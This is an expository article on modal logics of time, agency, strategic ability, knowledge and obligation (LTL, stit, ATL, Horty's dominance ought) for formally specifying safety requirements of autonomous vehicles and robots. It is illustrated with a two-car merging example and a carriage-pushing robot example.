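# Logics of Knowledge, Ability and Obligation for Specifying Safe Autonomous Systems

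## Why safety requirements need more than temporal logic

Modal logics are formal languages with operators, such as "necessarily", "always", "agent i knows that" and "it is obligatory that", which are placed before a statement to specify how it holds. Philosophers developed most of these logics in the twentieth century, and computer scientists adopted one family, the temporal logics, to state what programs and machines must do over time. Other families deal with what an agent can guarantee, what it knows or believes, and what it ought to do. Engineers of cars, drones and robots have used these families much less, although many requirements for such machines concern these subjects.

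A formal specification is a requirement written in a language with exact rules of meaning, so there is a definite answer to whether a system meets it. "At every moment the gap to the car ahead is longer than the braking distance" qualifies once someone has fixed how to compute the gap and the braking distance, but "The car should drive safely" is too vague. Specifications belong to the wider field of formal methods. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) describes these as mathematically rigorous approaches to developing software and systems. The usual technique is model checking, in which an algorithm decides whether a formula holds in a model of the system. Testing tries only some cases, whereas model checking covers every behaviour of the model, but not behaviour of the real system that the model leaves out.

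Azaiez and colleagues surveyed 181 papers on autonomous robots from 2007 to 2024, 130 of which used model checking. Ninety papers expressed the required properties in temporal logic, another 21 used a probabilistic version of it, and 21 more used other logics. They guess that temporal logic is more common because its properties are easier to explain to stakeholders. Its popularity is therefore little evidence that it is enough for specifying safety requirements.

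### Possible worlds

All of these logics start from a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be, in which every basic statement is either true or false. An accessibility relation specifies which worlds are relevant, or accessible, from each world. The formula □p ("box p") is true at a world w if p is true at every world accessible from w. The formula ◇p ("diamond p") is true at w if p is true at one or more of those worlds. Each operator can be defined using the other, since ◇p is equivalent to ¬□¬p, where ¬ means "not".

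The meaning of the box depends on the accessibility relation. If the accessible worlds are all the possible ones, □p means "necessarily p". If they are the worlds compatible with what agent i knows, □p means "agent i knows that p" and is written K_i p. If they are the worlds in which everyone does what they should, □p means "it is obligatory that p".

The properties of the accessibility relation also determine which inferences are valid. If every world is accessible from itself (a reflexive relation), then □p implies p, because p holds at all worlds accessible from the current one, including the current one itself. If every world is only required to have at least one accessible world, possibly a different one (a serial relation), then □p still implies ◇p but no longer implies p. Most of the case against using temporal logic for duties rests on this difference.

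### Time as a line and as a tree

In temporal logic the worlds are moments and the accessibility relation is the order of time. Arthur Prior, a philosopher interested in free will and the open future, introduced logics of this kind in the 1950s. The version most common in computer science is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. It treats time as a sequence of separate steps and has four main operators:

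- X p, "next p": p holds at the next moment.
- □p, "always p": p holds now and at every later moment.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later moment.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before that.

(Textbooks often write G and F for "always" and "eventually", as in Brno University of Technology's *Temporal Logics*, a set of lecture slides. The box and diamond leave F free to stand for "forbidden".)

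A program can evaluate these operators one step at a time, because each can be rewritten in terms of what holds now and what holds at the next moment. "Always p" is equivalent to "p now, and at the next moment always p". "p until q" is equivalent to "q now, or else p now and at the next moment p until q".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) gives □(sent → (¬marked U acknowledged)) as a typical specification. It requires that whenever someone sends a message, an acknowledgement eventually comes back, and the system does not mark the message "sent" before then. Because U ("until") requires the awaited event to happen, a traffic-light rule of the same form, □(red → (¬cross U green)), is false of a car that waits forever at a light stuck on red. The car has done nothing wrong, but the formula cannot express this because it describes a course of events without specifying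 who was responsible for each part.

LTL describes a single course of events. A car in traffic faces many possible courses, depending on what it and everyone else do, and branching-time logics represent these as a tree of moments. Any two different moments that precede a third are themselves ordered, so the tree branches only toward the future. A history is one complete path through the tree. A formula is true or false at a moment on a given history, and two further operators range over histories: ∀ ("on every history through this moment") and ∃ ("on some history through this moment"). For example, ∀□¬collision means that no possible future contains a collision, and ∃◇collision means that some possible future does. CTL* combines these operators freely with those of LTL and includes LTL itself.

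### Four statements about a lane change

How much a tree of histories leaves out is easiest to see from four sentences that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, set side by side:

- The car will change lanes. The sentence is silent on whether the car plays any active part. It may hit a slippery patch and slide across.
- The car can change lanes. This is about ability, and the car may never use it.
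- The car sees to it that it changes lanes. This is about agency: the car ensures the change.
- The car ought to change lanes. This is about obligation, and the car may fail to meet it.

No two of these are equivalent, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want a logic whose operators distinguish them. Temporal logic can express "will", but the word has two readings when time branches. On the reading Prior associated with William of Ockham, "the car will change lanes" is true if the car does so on the history under consideration. On the reading he associated with C. S. Peirce, the car must do so on every history. This may be why an earlier version of the work, *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020), classifies the sentence as a statement of possibility, while the later version classifies it as one of necessity.

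"Can" looks within reach too, as ∃◇change-lanes. But that formula is true if there is any history on which the car ends up in the other lane, including one on which a truck shoves it there. Ability in the sense that matters for safety is an option open to the car that gets it across whatever the others do. To express this, the model must record which histories each choice of the car leaves open. Stit logics add that record. (The name abbreviates "sees to it that": an agent's present choice makes a statement true whatever everyone else does.)

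"Ought" and "can" are different ideas, but how closely they are connected is disputed. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that a car might fail in its obligation because it is unable to change lanes. In the logic they adopt, though, an agent ought to ensure only what all of its best available actions guarantee, so a car that cannot change lanes has no obligation to do so. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) describes a minimal "ought implies can" principle as built into the traditional form of this logic, and adds that most philosophers who have discussed the principle favour a weaker or stronger version.

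### Why "always p" cannot mean "p is obligatory"

The "always" operator of temporal logic, □, cannot also express duties. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show this with an argument from older work in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. "Always" covers the present moment, so □lane implies lane. If □lane meant "the car ought to stay in its lane", this implication would mean "if the car ought to be in its lane, it is in its lane", which is false whenever a car drifts out of a lane it ought to be in.

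The problem gets worse if the car does drift. We then have both □lane and ¬lane, which contradict each other because □lane implies lane. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so we can derive that the car ought to steer back and also that it ought to accelerate into oncoming traffic. Reading the diamond as "permissible" fails too. Whenever the box is truth-implying, p implies ◇p, so any collision that occurred would be permissible.

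*Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) illustrates the point with a stop sign. If "the car should stop" means that the car stops in every accessible world, then the car has no way to break the rule.

An engineer can treat □lane as a test of each run rather than an assertion that the car stays in its lane. If the car drifts, the formula is false of that run. This reading seems right, and it explains why temporal logic works well for requirements that a machine must never break. But the test only gives a pass or a fail, so a car that drifts for half a second and steers back fails □lane just as one that keeps drifting does. The engineer can add a second formula, say □(¬lane → ◇lane), to demand recovery, but the formulas do not express that the second is a fallback, or that satisfying it does not excuse the original breach.

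Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's claim that logics of necessity "cannot" express duties is a little too strong. Stig Kanger and Alan Anderson independently found a way to get obligation out of necessity by adding one special statement, d, which means "all normative demands are met". "p is obligatory" then becomes □(d → p), which means that p holds wherever all demands are met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) reports that, if d is assumed to be possible, this reproduces exactly the theorems of the standard logic of obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention the reduction in a footnote, and they object to such devices because they think a logic should not require a new basic statement for each new concept. □ cannot express duties by itself, but with d it can express at least simple ones. Someone must still decide which worlds meet all the demands, and d carries no information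 about whose duty is at stake.

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic, SDL for short, is the benchmark system. It takes one operator as basic, O p, "it is obligatory that p", and defines the other two from it:

- P p, "it is permissible that p", means ¬O¬p.
- F p, "it is forbidden that p", means O¬p.

Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic. By the first axiom, if "p implies q" and p are both obligatory, then q is obligatory. By the second, if p is obligatory, then ¬p is not (O p → ¬O¬p). The rule makes every theorem of the logic obligatory. Few people would defend this rule as ethics, but it keeps the mathematics simple.

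In terms of worlds, O p is true at w if p holds at every world that is acceptable from the standpoint of w. The relation is serial, so there is always at least one acceptable world. This makes obligations consistent, because if O p and O¬p both held, p and ¬p would both be true at that world. But w need not be acceptable from its own standpoint, so the car can leave its lane in the real world without contradiction, even if it stays there in every acceptable world. SDL is also called KD after its axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* records. Shea-Blymyer's survey calls it an S5 logic, which must be a slip, because in S5 the box implies truth and no obligation could be violated.

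Some of SDL's well-known weaknesses matter for machines. Its consistency axiom rules out true dilemmas. If one traffic rule requires a car to stop at once and another forbids stopping on the level crossing where it is, SDL yields a contradiction. This is useful for finding clashes in a rule book, but it doesn't determine what the car should do. SDL also cannot represent gaps in the rules. It classifies every act as obligatory, forbidden or optional, so a manoeuvre that the drafters of a traffic code never considered looks the same as one they deliberately left free. In SDL, "the car ought to brake" implies "the car ought to brake or accelerate", which is harmless as a remark about acceptable worlds but a bad instruction for a controller. SDL also mishandles duties that arise only once someone has broken another duty.

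### Obligations with an agent's name on them

When several cars share a road, a more basic gap is that O applies to states of affairs, so "It ought to be that no collision occurs" leaves open who must do what. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, complain that SDL has "no agent in the picture", nor any action for an agent to perform. They conclude that a logic for governing robots needs operators that name an agent.

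The parts of such a logic were developed over about fifty years. Georg Henrik von Wright launched deontic logic as a symbolic discipline in 1951. According to the encyclopedia article *Modal Logic*, Saul Kripke, Kanger and Jaakko Hintikka published the first accounts centred on the accessibility relation. Hintikka used this approach to found the logic of knowledge and belief. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed the logic of "seeing to it that" (stit), and set it out at length in a 2001 book with Ming Xu. In the same year, John Horty published a theory of what agents ought to do, based on stit and a ranking of histories by value. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello then proposed using Horty's logic for robots, so that a robot would perform only actions that one can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans have chosen.

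The demonstration involves two robots in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could withhold an expensive painkiller to save money. Bringsjord and colleagues tested whether the best outcome, with neither patient harmed, was provable from each of four candidate ethical codes. It was provable only from the code that obliges each robot to refrain. The proof assumes that the robots fulfil their stringent obligations, so it does not show that they will obey the code. Bringsjord and colleagues also admit that their method did not yet handle situations where people have already failed in their own duties.

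A smaller case shows more clearly what naming an agent adds. Car A is on a slip road, and car B is in the lane that A would merge into. A either yields or merges at the same moment that B either keeps its speed or slows. They collide only if A merges and B keeps its speed.

| | Car B keeps its speed | Car B slows |
|---|---|---|
| Car A yields | no collision | no collision |
| Car A merges | collision | no collision |

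Four histories pass through this moment, one for each cell. In temporal logic, we can state that a collision is possible (∃◇collision is true) and that safety is not assured (∀□¬collision is false). Both formulas would have the same truth values if the outcome depended on a patch of ice rather than on the agents' choices. In a logic that names agents, we can also state that A can prevent the collision alone by yielding, and that B can do so alone by slowing.

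A drafter who misplaces the word "not" can write a safety requirement that car A cannot violate. One such rule is "A ought not to see to it that there is a collision". A keeps this rule even on the history where the cars crash, because merging alone does not ensure a crash, as B might have slowed. The rule "A ought to see to it that there is no collision" is much stricter, and A can satisfy it only by yielding. If A merges and B brakes in time, there is no collision, but A has still broken the rule because avoiding the collision depended on B.

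The same strict rule for B would require B to slow. The table lists only what can happen, so it doesn't determine whether the duty falls on A, on B or on both. Determining that requires a ranking of the four histories, or a rule of the road from outside the model.

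## What an agent or a group can guarantee

In the merging example, we did not settle whose duty it is to avoid the crash. That question only makes sense once we know what each car can do about the crash on its own and what takes both of them. We can work this out in stit logics, which record the histories that each choice leaves open.

### Choices as sets of histories

Take a moment m and let H_m be the set of all histories that pass through it. A choice is a set of histories from H_m, namely those that can still happen once the agent has acted. The choices of one agent at one moment do not overlap, and together they make up the whole of H_m, so each history belongs to exactly one of them. Four histories pass through the moment when car A reaches the end of the slip road:

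- h1: A yields and B keeps its speed.
- h2: A yields and B slows.
- h3: A merges and B keeps its speed, and they collide.
- h4: A merges and B slows.

A's choices are {h1, h2} (yield) and {h3, h4} (merge). B's choices are {h1, h3} (keep speed) and {h2, h4} (slow). Neither car can select a single history on its own.

Stit models require independence of agents, which means that whichever choice each agent makes, at least one history belongs to all of those choices. Boudou and Lorini (2018) write in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* that agents "can never be deprived of choices" by the choices of others. Suppose two cars head for the same gap, and the model lists "occupy the gap" as a choice for each. Only one car fits, so the two choices have no history in common and the model violates independence. The model should instead list "steer toward the gap", with a crash among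 the outcomes. Independence covers only simultaneous choices, so one car can still take options away from the other for the next moment by pulling in front of it.

The other condition is "no choice between undivided histories". If two histories are still undivided at some later moment, no agent can choose between them now. The condition therefore distinguishes present choices from plans. A driver ten minutes from a fork may plan to go left, but cannot yet choose the left-hand histories over the right-hand ones because they have not split. In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, Rong and Ding (2025) require that if two histories are still identical at the next step, every agent acts the same way in both at the current step.

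### Two ways of seeing to it

The basic operator is the Chellas stit, named after the logician Brian Chellas. The formula [i cstit: p] is true at m on history h if p is true at m on every history in the choice of agent i that contains h. This means that i's current choice guarantees p, whatever else happens. The deliberative stit, [i dstit: p], adds that p must be false at m on at least one history through m. That history must lie in another of i's choices, so i could have made a choice that did not guarantee p.

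Let p be □¬collision, which is true on h1, h2 and h4. On h2, A's choice is {h1, h2} and p holds on both, so A sees to it that there is no collision. So does B, whose choice {h2, h4} is also free of collisions. On h4 only B sees to it, since A's choice {h3, h4} includes the collision on h3.

On an empty road, the Chellas and deliberative operators give different results. No history contains a collision, so whatever A does, it sees to it that there is none in the Chellas sense but not in the deliberative sense. An investigator who wants to credit A with preventing a crash therefore needs the deliberative operator. Its drawback is that, unlike the Chellas operator, it does not carry over to logical consequences. A car that deliberatively sees to it that there is no collision does not deliberatively see to it that there is either a collision or none, because that could not have been false. Shea-Blymyer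 and Abbas keep both operators in their logic for cars and regard them as complementary.

We can now define A's ability to avoid collisions as ∃[A cstit: □¬collision]. This formula is true if there is some history through this moment on which A sees to it that no collision occurs, which means that A has a choice that guarantees it.

Independence implies that no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something, unless that thing was going to be true anyway. Suppose that on history h, A sees to it that B sees to it that p. Take any other history h′ through the same moment. By independence, A's choice on h and B's choice on h′ share some history. On that shared history B sees to it that p, so p holds throughout B's choice there, which includes h′. Since h′ was arbitrary, p holds on every history through the moment. A therefore cannot meet a requirement to make B slow down at this very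 moment. A can only influence what B does at a later moment, for example by signalling now.

### What takes both cars

A group's choice is the set of histories that belong to every member's choice. If A merges and B slows, their joint choice is {h4}. The table shows who can guarantee what.

| Outcome | True on | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | h1, h2, h4 | yes, by yielding | yes, by slowing | yes |
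| A stays out of the lane | h1, h2 | yes, by yielding | no | yes |
| A merges safely | h4 | no | no | yes, if A merges and B slows |

Group ability is a weak property, because the group operator requires only that a suitable joint choice exists, not that the members communicate or agree on it. Vehicle A may merge because it expects vehicle B to slow, while B keeps its speed because it expects A to yield. They then crash, even though together they could have ensured a safe merge.

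The example is also an easy case for A, since yielding protects it completely. In the highway controller that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check, a reckless driver can hit the car from almost any state, so the car needs the other drivers' cooperation even to guarantee that it avoids a collision.

### Having a strategy

Most safety requirements concern long stretches of driving, in which an agent must make many good choices. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to handle such requirements, in papers from 1997 onward. Its models are concurrent game structures. In each state, all the agents simultaneously choose from their own available actions, and the combination of those actions determines the next state.

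The new operator is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, where the coalition C can be any set of agents, including the empty set. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩□p is true at a state if the members of C have strategies that together keep p true forever, whatever the other agents do. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X p and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(p U q) work the same way for "next" and "until". In ATL each temporal operator needs its own coalition operator directly in front of it, while the larger logic ATL* drops this restriction. If C contains every agent, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ amounts to ∃ ("on some history"), and if C is empty it amounts to ∀ ("on every history"). The coalitions of interest for safety contain some of the agents but not all of them.

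Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, use an example in which two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a circular track with three positions, 0, 1 and 2. At each step, each robot either pushes or waits. If only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves one place in the order 0, 1, 2, 0. If only robot 2 pushes, it moves one place the other way. If both push or both wait, it stays put.

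Suppose the carriage is at position 0 and position 1 is dangerous. Robot 1 cannot force the carriage to move to any particular position, because robot 2 can always cancel its push. But robot 1 can keep the carriage out of position 1 forever by waiting when the carriage is at 0 and pushing when it is at 2. So ⟨⟨1⟩⟩□¬pos1 is true.

The stit formula ∃[1 cstit: □¬pos1] is false in the same situation. If robot 1 waits now, it may still fail to push later, when the carriage is at 2. The histories on which it pushes then have not yet divided from those on which it doesn't, so no choice it makes now can guarantee that it will push. For a goal about the next step only, the two formulas have the same truth value.

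Stit and ATL also differ in what they can describe. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) contrasts stit statements, which are about a moment on a particular history, with ATL statements, which are about a state and cannot express properties of actions. In the merging example, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□¬collision is true even on h3, where A merges and crashes, because A had a way to avoid the collision. ATL is therefore useful for checking whether a car's design always gives it a safe strategy, while an accident investigation needs stit to describe what the car did.

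ATL and stit logic can share one language. *From ATL to Stit Theory* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) details how to embed ATL into a stit logic that has a separate operator for strategic ability. Boudou and Lorini interpret stit over concurrent game structures, after relaxing the rule that the agents' joint action determines the next state. Under that rule, an engineer would have to model an outside influence, such as a patch of ice, as an additional agent. Boudou and Lorini prove that a formula is satisfiable on the relaxed structures if and only if it is satisfiable on trees of moments.

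### When the agent cannot tell where it is

So far robot 1 has known the carriage's position. Bulling and colleagues then restrict its view so that it sees only the colour of the surface, which is the same at positions 0 and 2. The goal considered here is to keep the carriage out of position 1 at just the next step.

| | Robot 1 waits | Robot 1 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Carriage at 0 | safe | may enter position 1 |
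| Carriage at 2 | may enter position 1 | safe |

Each situation has a safe action, but neither action is safe in both. A car has the same problem with braking when it cannot tell whether the danger is a stopped lorry ahead or a fast one behind. In the original form of ATL, "wait at 0, push at 2" still counts as a strategy, although robot 1 cannot follow it because it cannot tell the two states apart.

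The remedy is to allow only uniform strategies, which choose the same action in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart. For an agent with memory, a situation is the whole sequence of states so far, and two sequences look alike to the agent if their states look alike at every step.

A uniform strategy can still succeed by luck. For example, robot 1 can follow the uniform strategy "always wait", which keeps the carriage out of position 1 at the next step if the carriage happens to be at position 0. Bulling and colleagues therefore make ⟨⟨C⟩⟩p true only if one uniform strategy succeeds from every state that some member of C cannot distinguish from the actual one. This condition is strict for groups. At position 0, even the two robots together cannot guarantee that the carriage avoids position 1, because robot 2 perceives only texture and cannot rule out that the carriage is already there.

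At position 0, robot 1 knows that a safe action exists, because one exists in both of the situations it considers possible, but it does not know which action is safe. Philosophers call the knowledge it has *de dicto* ("i knows that there is a strategy that works") and the knowledge it lacks *de re* ("there is a strategy that i knows to work"). The formal difference is the order of "knows" and "there is". *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) gives a game in which a player knows that some reply wins, whatever the opponent has just done, but does not know which one.

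Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge added the knowledge operator K_i to ATL in 2003, which lets engineers combine knowledge and ability in one formula. A natural way to write "the robot knows how to stay safe" in the extended logic is K_i⟨⟨i⟩⟩□safe. If ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ ranges over strategies that work from the actual state, this formula expresses only *de dicto* knowledge, meaning that the robot knows some strategy will keep it safe but may not know which one.

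One group can know that a strategy works while another carries it out. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) includes an operator for expressing that there is a particular uniform strategy for group G that group H knows will succeed. For example, H could be a control room and G a team of drones. Each drone may lack the information to pick a safe plan but still be able to follow one that the control room gives it.

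Memory can make up for poor sensors. The two robots have a joint strategy for bringing the carriage to a chosen position and keeping it there only if they have memory. One pushes for three steps while the other waits. After that, both know where the carriage is and can take it straight to its destination.

### What a computer can decide

A program can check whether a formula is true in at least one model (satisfiability) or in a given model (model checking). Engineers can use satisfiability checking to test a set of requirements for contradictions before anyone builds a system.

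For temporal stit with operators for individual agents only, Boudou and Lorini prove that satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete. A program can always determine whether a set of rules, written as a formula in this logic, is consistent, but in the worst case its running time grows like 2 to the power of 2 to the power of the formula's length. CTL* has the same complexity, so adding operators for individual agents does not make consistency checking harder by this measure. Such checking is realistic for short sets of rules, or for long ones that happen to be easy.

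With three or more agents and an operator for every group, satisfiability is undecidable, so no program can correctly decide for every formula whether it is satisfiable. This holds even if the formulas mention only groups of one or two agents. An engineer can avoid the problem by giving up the groups between a single agent and the whole set. Rong and Ding keep operators for each individual and for all agents together, add obligations, and show that satisfiability is decidable. Their models are sets of numbered sequences of states, which differ slightly from full trees. The requirements for two merging cars can be written in this language because the only group is the pair. With three cars, the language cannot express what two of them can guarantee together.

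Model checking ATL with full information is much easier, taking time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. To check ⟨⟨1⟩⟩□¬pos1, the algorithm starts with the states where the carriage is not at position 1, namely 0 and 2. It then discards any state from which robot 1 cannot force the next state to stay in the set. Robot 1 can wait at 0 and push at 2, so the algorithm discards neither state and the formula is true at both. These actions make up the strategy. With full information, a coalition that can achieve an ATL goal can do so by looking only at the current state, so memory gives it no advantage.

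Linear time helps mainly with small teams, because the size of the model counts every combination of the agents' actions. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 combinations at a single state. Practical model checkers read compact descriptions instead of listing every combination, but Boudou and Lorini report that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for one such description language.

The step-by-step method fails when agents have incomplete information and no memory. An agent must choose the same action in all states that look the same to it, so the algorithm cannot build the strategy one state at a time. It has to guess a complete uniform strategy and then check it. An agent with 20 distinguishable observations and three actions has about 3.5 billion such strategies. Bulling and colleagues show that the problem is P^NP-complete, which means it can be solved with a moderate number of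 calls to a solver for hard search problems. According to a correction attached to their survey, even deciding what a coalition can force in a single step is NP-hard once the coalition has more than two members. For small systems, a good solver may still finish the search.

Model checking is undecidable when agents have incomplete information and perfect recall, meaning that they remember everything they have observed. Alur and colleagues had announced this result based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They show how to turn any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, into a system of three agents. Agents 1 and 2 each see only part of the state. The system's possible runs, placed side by side, encode the cells of the machine's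 tape. Some neighbouring runs look the same to agent 1 and others look the same to agent 2, and an agent must act the same way in runs it cannot tell apart. This passes information from cell to cell, and any wrong action leads to an error state. Agents 1 and 2 can therefore avoid the error state forever if and only if the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide for all machines.

The goal in this proof, "always ok", is among the simplest safety requirements, so an engineer cannot avoid undecidability by writing simpler formulas. But the proof rules out only a method that works for every system. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove that model checking is decidable for some classes of system, including those with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least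 as much as the one below. A convoy in which every vehicle relays all its sensor data to the one in front would qualify, but two robots with different blind spots, like those pushing the carriage, would not. Model checking also becomes decidable if each agent has a fixed amount of memory, because there are then finitely many strategies to search. Any strategy found this way gives a genuine guarantee, but if the search finds none, a strategy that needs more memory may still exist.

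## What an agent or a group ought to do

An agent may be able to guarantee an outcome without having a duty to do so. In the merging example, each car can prevent the crash alone, and a stit model contains no basis for requiring this of one rather than the other. Horty's theory of obligation adds that basis by assigning every history a number that measures how good it is. An agent's duties then follow from these values and the choices already in the model.

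### From values to duties

Suppose a designer gives the four histories of the merging example these values:

| | Car B keeps its speed | Car B slows |
|---|---|---|
| Car A yields | 8 | 7 |
| Car A merges | 0 (collision) | 6 |

The best outcome is that A waits and B drives on. It is slightly worse if B slows for no reason, and a little worse still if B slows to let A in. Both cars share these values, but their duties can differ because their choices differ.

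Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adopt Horty's theory for cars. It gets from values to duties in four steps:

1. Fix the background states. For A, a background state is a combination of choices by all the other agents, here just "B keeps its speed" or "B slows". By independence, each of A's actions is possible in each state.
2. Compare actions state by state. Action K′ weakly dominates action K if, in every background state, every history that K′ leaves open is at least as good as every history that K leaves open. K′ strictly dominates K if, in addition, K does not weakly dominate K′.
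3. Keep the optimal actions, meaning those that no other action strictly dominates.
4. Derive the duties. O[i cstit: p], "agent i ought to see to it that p", is true if every optimal action of i guarantees p.

The last step defines the dominance ought. If B keeps its speed, yielding gives 8 and merging gives 0. If B slows, yielding gives 7 and merging gives 6. Yielding therefore strictly dominates merging and is A's only optimal action, so A ought to see to it that there is no collision.

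For B, keeping its speed is better if A yields (8 against 7), but slowing is better if A merges (6 against 0). Neither action dominates, so both are optimal, and B ought to ensure only what both actions guarantee. Keeping its speed does not guarantee that there is no collision, so with these values only A has a duty to prevent one.

Step 3 relies on there being an optimal action, which is certain only if the agent has finitely many actions. A car that should stop as close as possible to a line without touching it has no best stopping point, because a closer one always exists. With no optimal actions, every statement would be trivially true of all of them, and the car would have a duty to do everything at once. Horty's full definition avoids this, and *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) adapts it to its own models. The definition requires that, for every action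 K that does not guarantee p, there is an action K′ that strictly dominates K and guarantees p, and that every action that weakly dominates K′ also guarantees p. The car then ought to stop within a metre of the line, and also within a centimetre, but it has no duty to stop at any particular point.

### How a duty can disappear

Suppose the designer raises the value of a smooth merge from 6 to 10 because it keeps traffic moving. Yielding is still better if B keeps its speed (8 against 0), but merging is now better if B slows (10 against 7). Neither action dominates the other, so A no longer has a duty to yield or a duty to see to it that there is no collision.

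Yielding dominates if and only if a successful merge is worth 7 or less. Above 7, lowering the value of the collision from 0 to minus one million would not restore the duty to yield, because dominance depends only on which action is better in each state, not on the size of the difference or the probability of each state. An expected ought depends on both, but someone must supply the probabilities. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) derives such an ought from the likelihood and desirability of outcomes.

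Chance can remove a duty in the same way. Suppose merging in front of a slowing B is usually worth 6, but worth 9 if a gap happens to open further ahead. Yielding is worth 7, so it no longer dominates merging, because merging leaves open a better history in that state.

This makes the dominance ought a cautious source of duties. Any duty it gives does not depend on guesses about what other drivers will do, which is a merit in a safety specification. But the absence of a duty to yield does not mean that merging is safe. To preserve the duty to yield, a designer must ensure that no lucky merge is worth more than a cautious wait.

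### What an agent may do

Permission is the dual of obligation, as in standard deontic logic (SDL), so P[i cstit: p] means ¬O[i cstit: ¬p]. A is not permitted to merge under the first set of values, since its only optimal action keeps it out of the lane, but it is permitted to merge under the second.

The definition makes the permission P[i cstit: p] true if at least one optimal action leaves p possible. This is weaker than Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's explanation, which is that the agent can ensure p without violating any obligation. For example, keeping its speed is optimal for B and leaves a collision possible, so the formula "B is permitted to see to it that there is a collision" is true, although B cannot bring one about alone.

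Rong and Ding discuss two ways to formalise a legal privilege, and the second avoids this result. The second, written here as ¬O[i cstit: ¬[i cstit: p]], is true in Horty's models only if some optimal action guarantees p. Under this reading, B has no permission to cause a crash, but A may still merge when a merge is worth 10. It seems the better choice for a rule book that grants permissions.

### Duties under a condition

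When a merge is worth 10, A has no duty to yield and no duty to merge, but merging in front of a car that keeps its speed would clearly be wrong. We can express this with a conditional obligation, O([i cstit: p]/q), which means that agent i ought to see to it that p under the condition q. To evaluate it, we set aside the actions that rule out q, compare the rest only on histories where q is true, and check that every action optimal in this comparison guarantees p.

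If the condition is "B keeps its speed", only the values 8 and 0 count, so A ought to yield. If it is "B slows", only 7 and 10 count, so A ought to merge. These conditional duties differ from an ordinary "if ... then" statement containing an unconditional ought. Read as an ordinary conditional, "If B keeps its speed, then A ought to yield" is false whenever B keeps its speed, because the ought still depends on comparing all four histories.

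A careless condition can hide a danger. The condition "there is no collision" removes the history with the crash from the comparison, and that history is the only reason not to merge. Only the case where B slows remains, and there merging scores 10 and not merging scores 7. So, given that there is no collision, A ought to merge. This formula is correct by the definition, but a controller that used it as an instruction would be assuming that the crash it should avoid will not happen. Conditions should describe the circumstances in which the agent acts rather than the desired outcome.

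### What to do after breaking a rule

Some duties apply only because someone has broken another one. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations, and Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that they are surprisingly hard to formalise. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. A traffic version has the same structure:

1. A ought to yield.
2. It ought to be that, if A yields, it does not signal a merge.
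3. If A does not yield, it ought to signal a merge.
4. A does not yield.

These sentences are consistent and none of them follows from the others, but each of the following translations into SDL loses one of these properties. The obvious translation is O yield, O(yield → ¬signal), ¬yield → O signal, and ¬yield. The first two imply O¬signal and the last two imply O signal, which contradict each other in SDL. If we instead write the second sentence as yield → O¬signal, it follows from the fourth, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. If we instead write the third as O(¬yield → signal), it follows from the first.

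Horty's conditional ought handles this case better. Suppose that, whatever B does, yielding silently is worth 8, yielding while signalling 7, merging with a signal 4 and merging silently 0. A's only optimal action is to yield silently, so A ought to do that. Merging with a signal is better than merging silently, so A ought to signal under the condition that it merges. These duties do not contradict each other, because A's merging does not make the conditional duty unconditional. What A ought to do at a moment is the same on every history through that moment, including those on which it does wrong.

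The drawback is that the unconditional duties are poor guidance for a car that is going to merge anyway. A still has an unconditional duty not to signal, so a controller that broke the duty to yield but kept this one would merge without signalling, which is the worst of the four options. The controller needs to use the duties that hold given that it breaks the duty to yield.

Other formalisms reach similar results by different means. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) makes each duty depend on a set of factual assumptions. A manager who does not review a budget ought not to submit it, and her duty to review it still holds when no facts are assumed. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) turn norms into soft constraints with priorities, and a solver looks for the solution that violates the least important ones. In their example,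 a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. They point out that the seaside rule is an exception that cancels the ban, whereas a white fence inland still violates the ban and is only the least one can do to put things right. A specification that treats fallback rules, such as the one about white fences, as exceptions therefore fails to record the violation.

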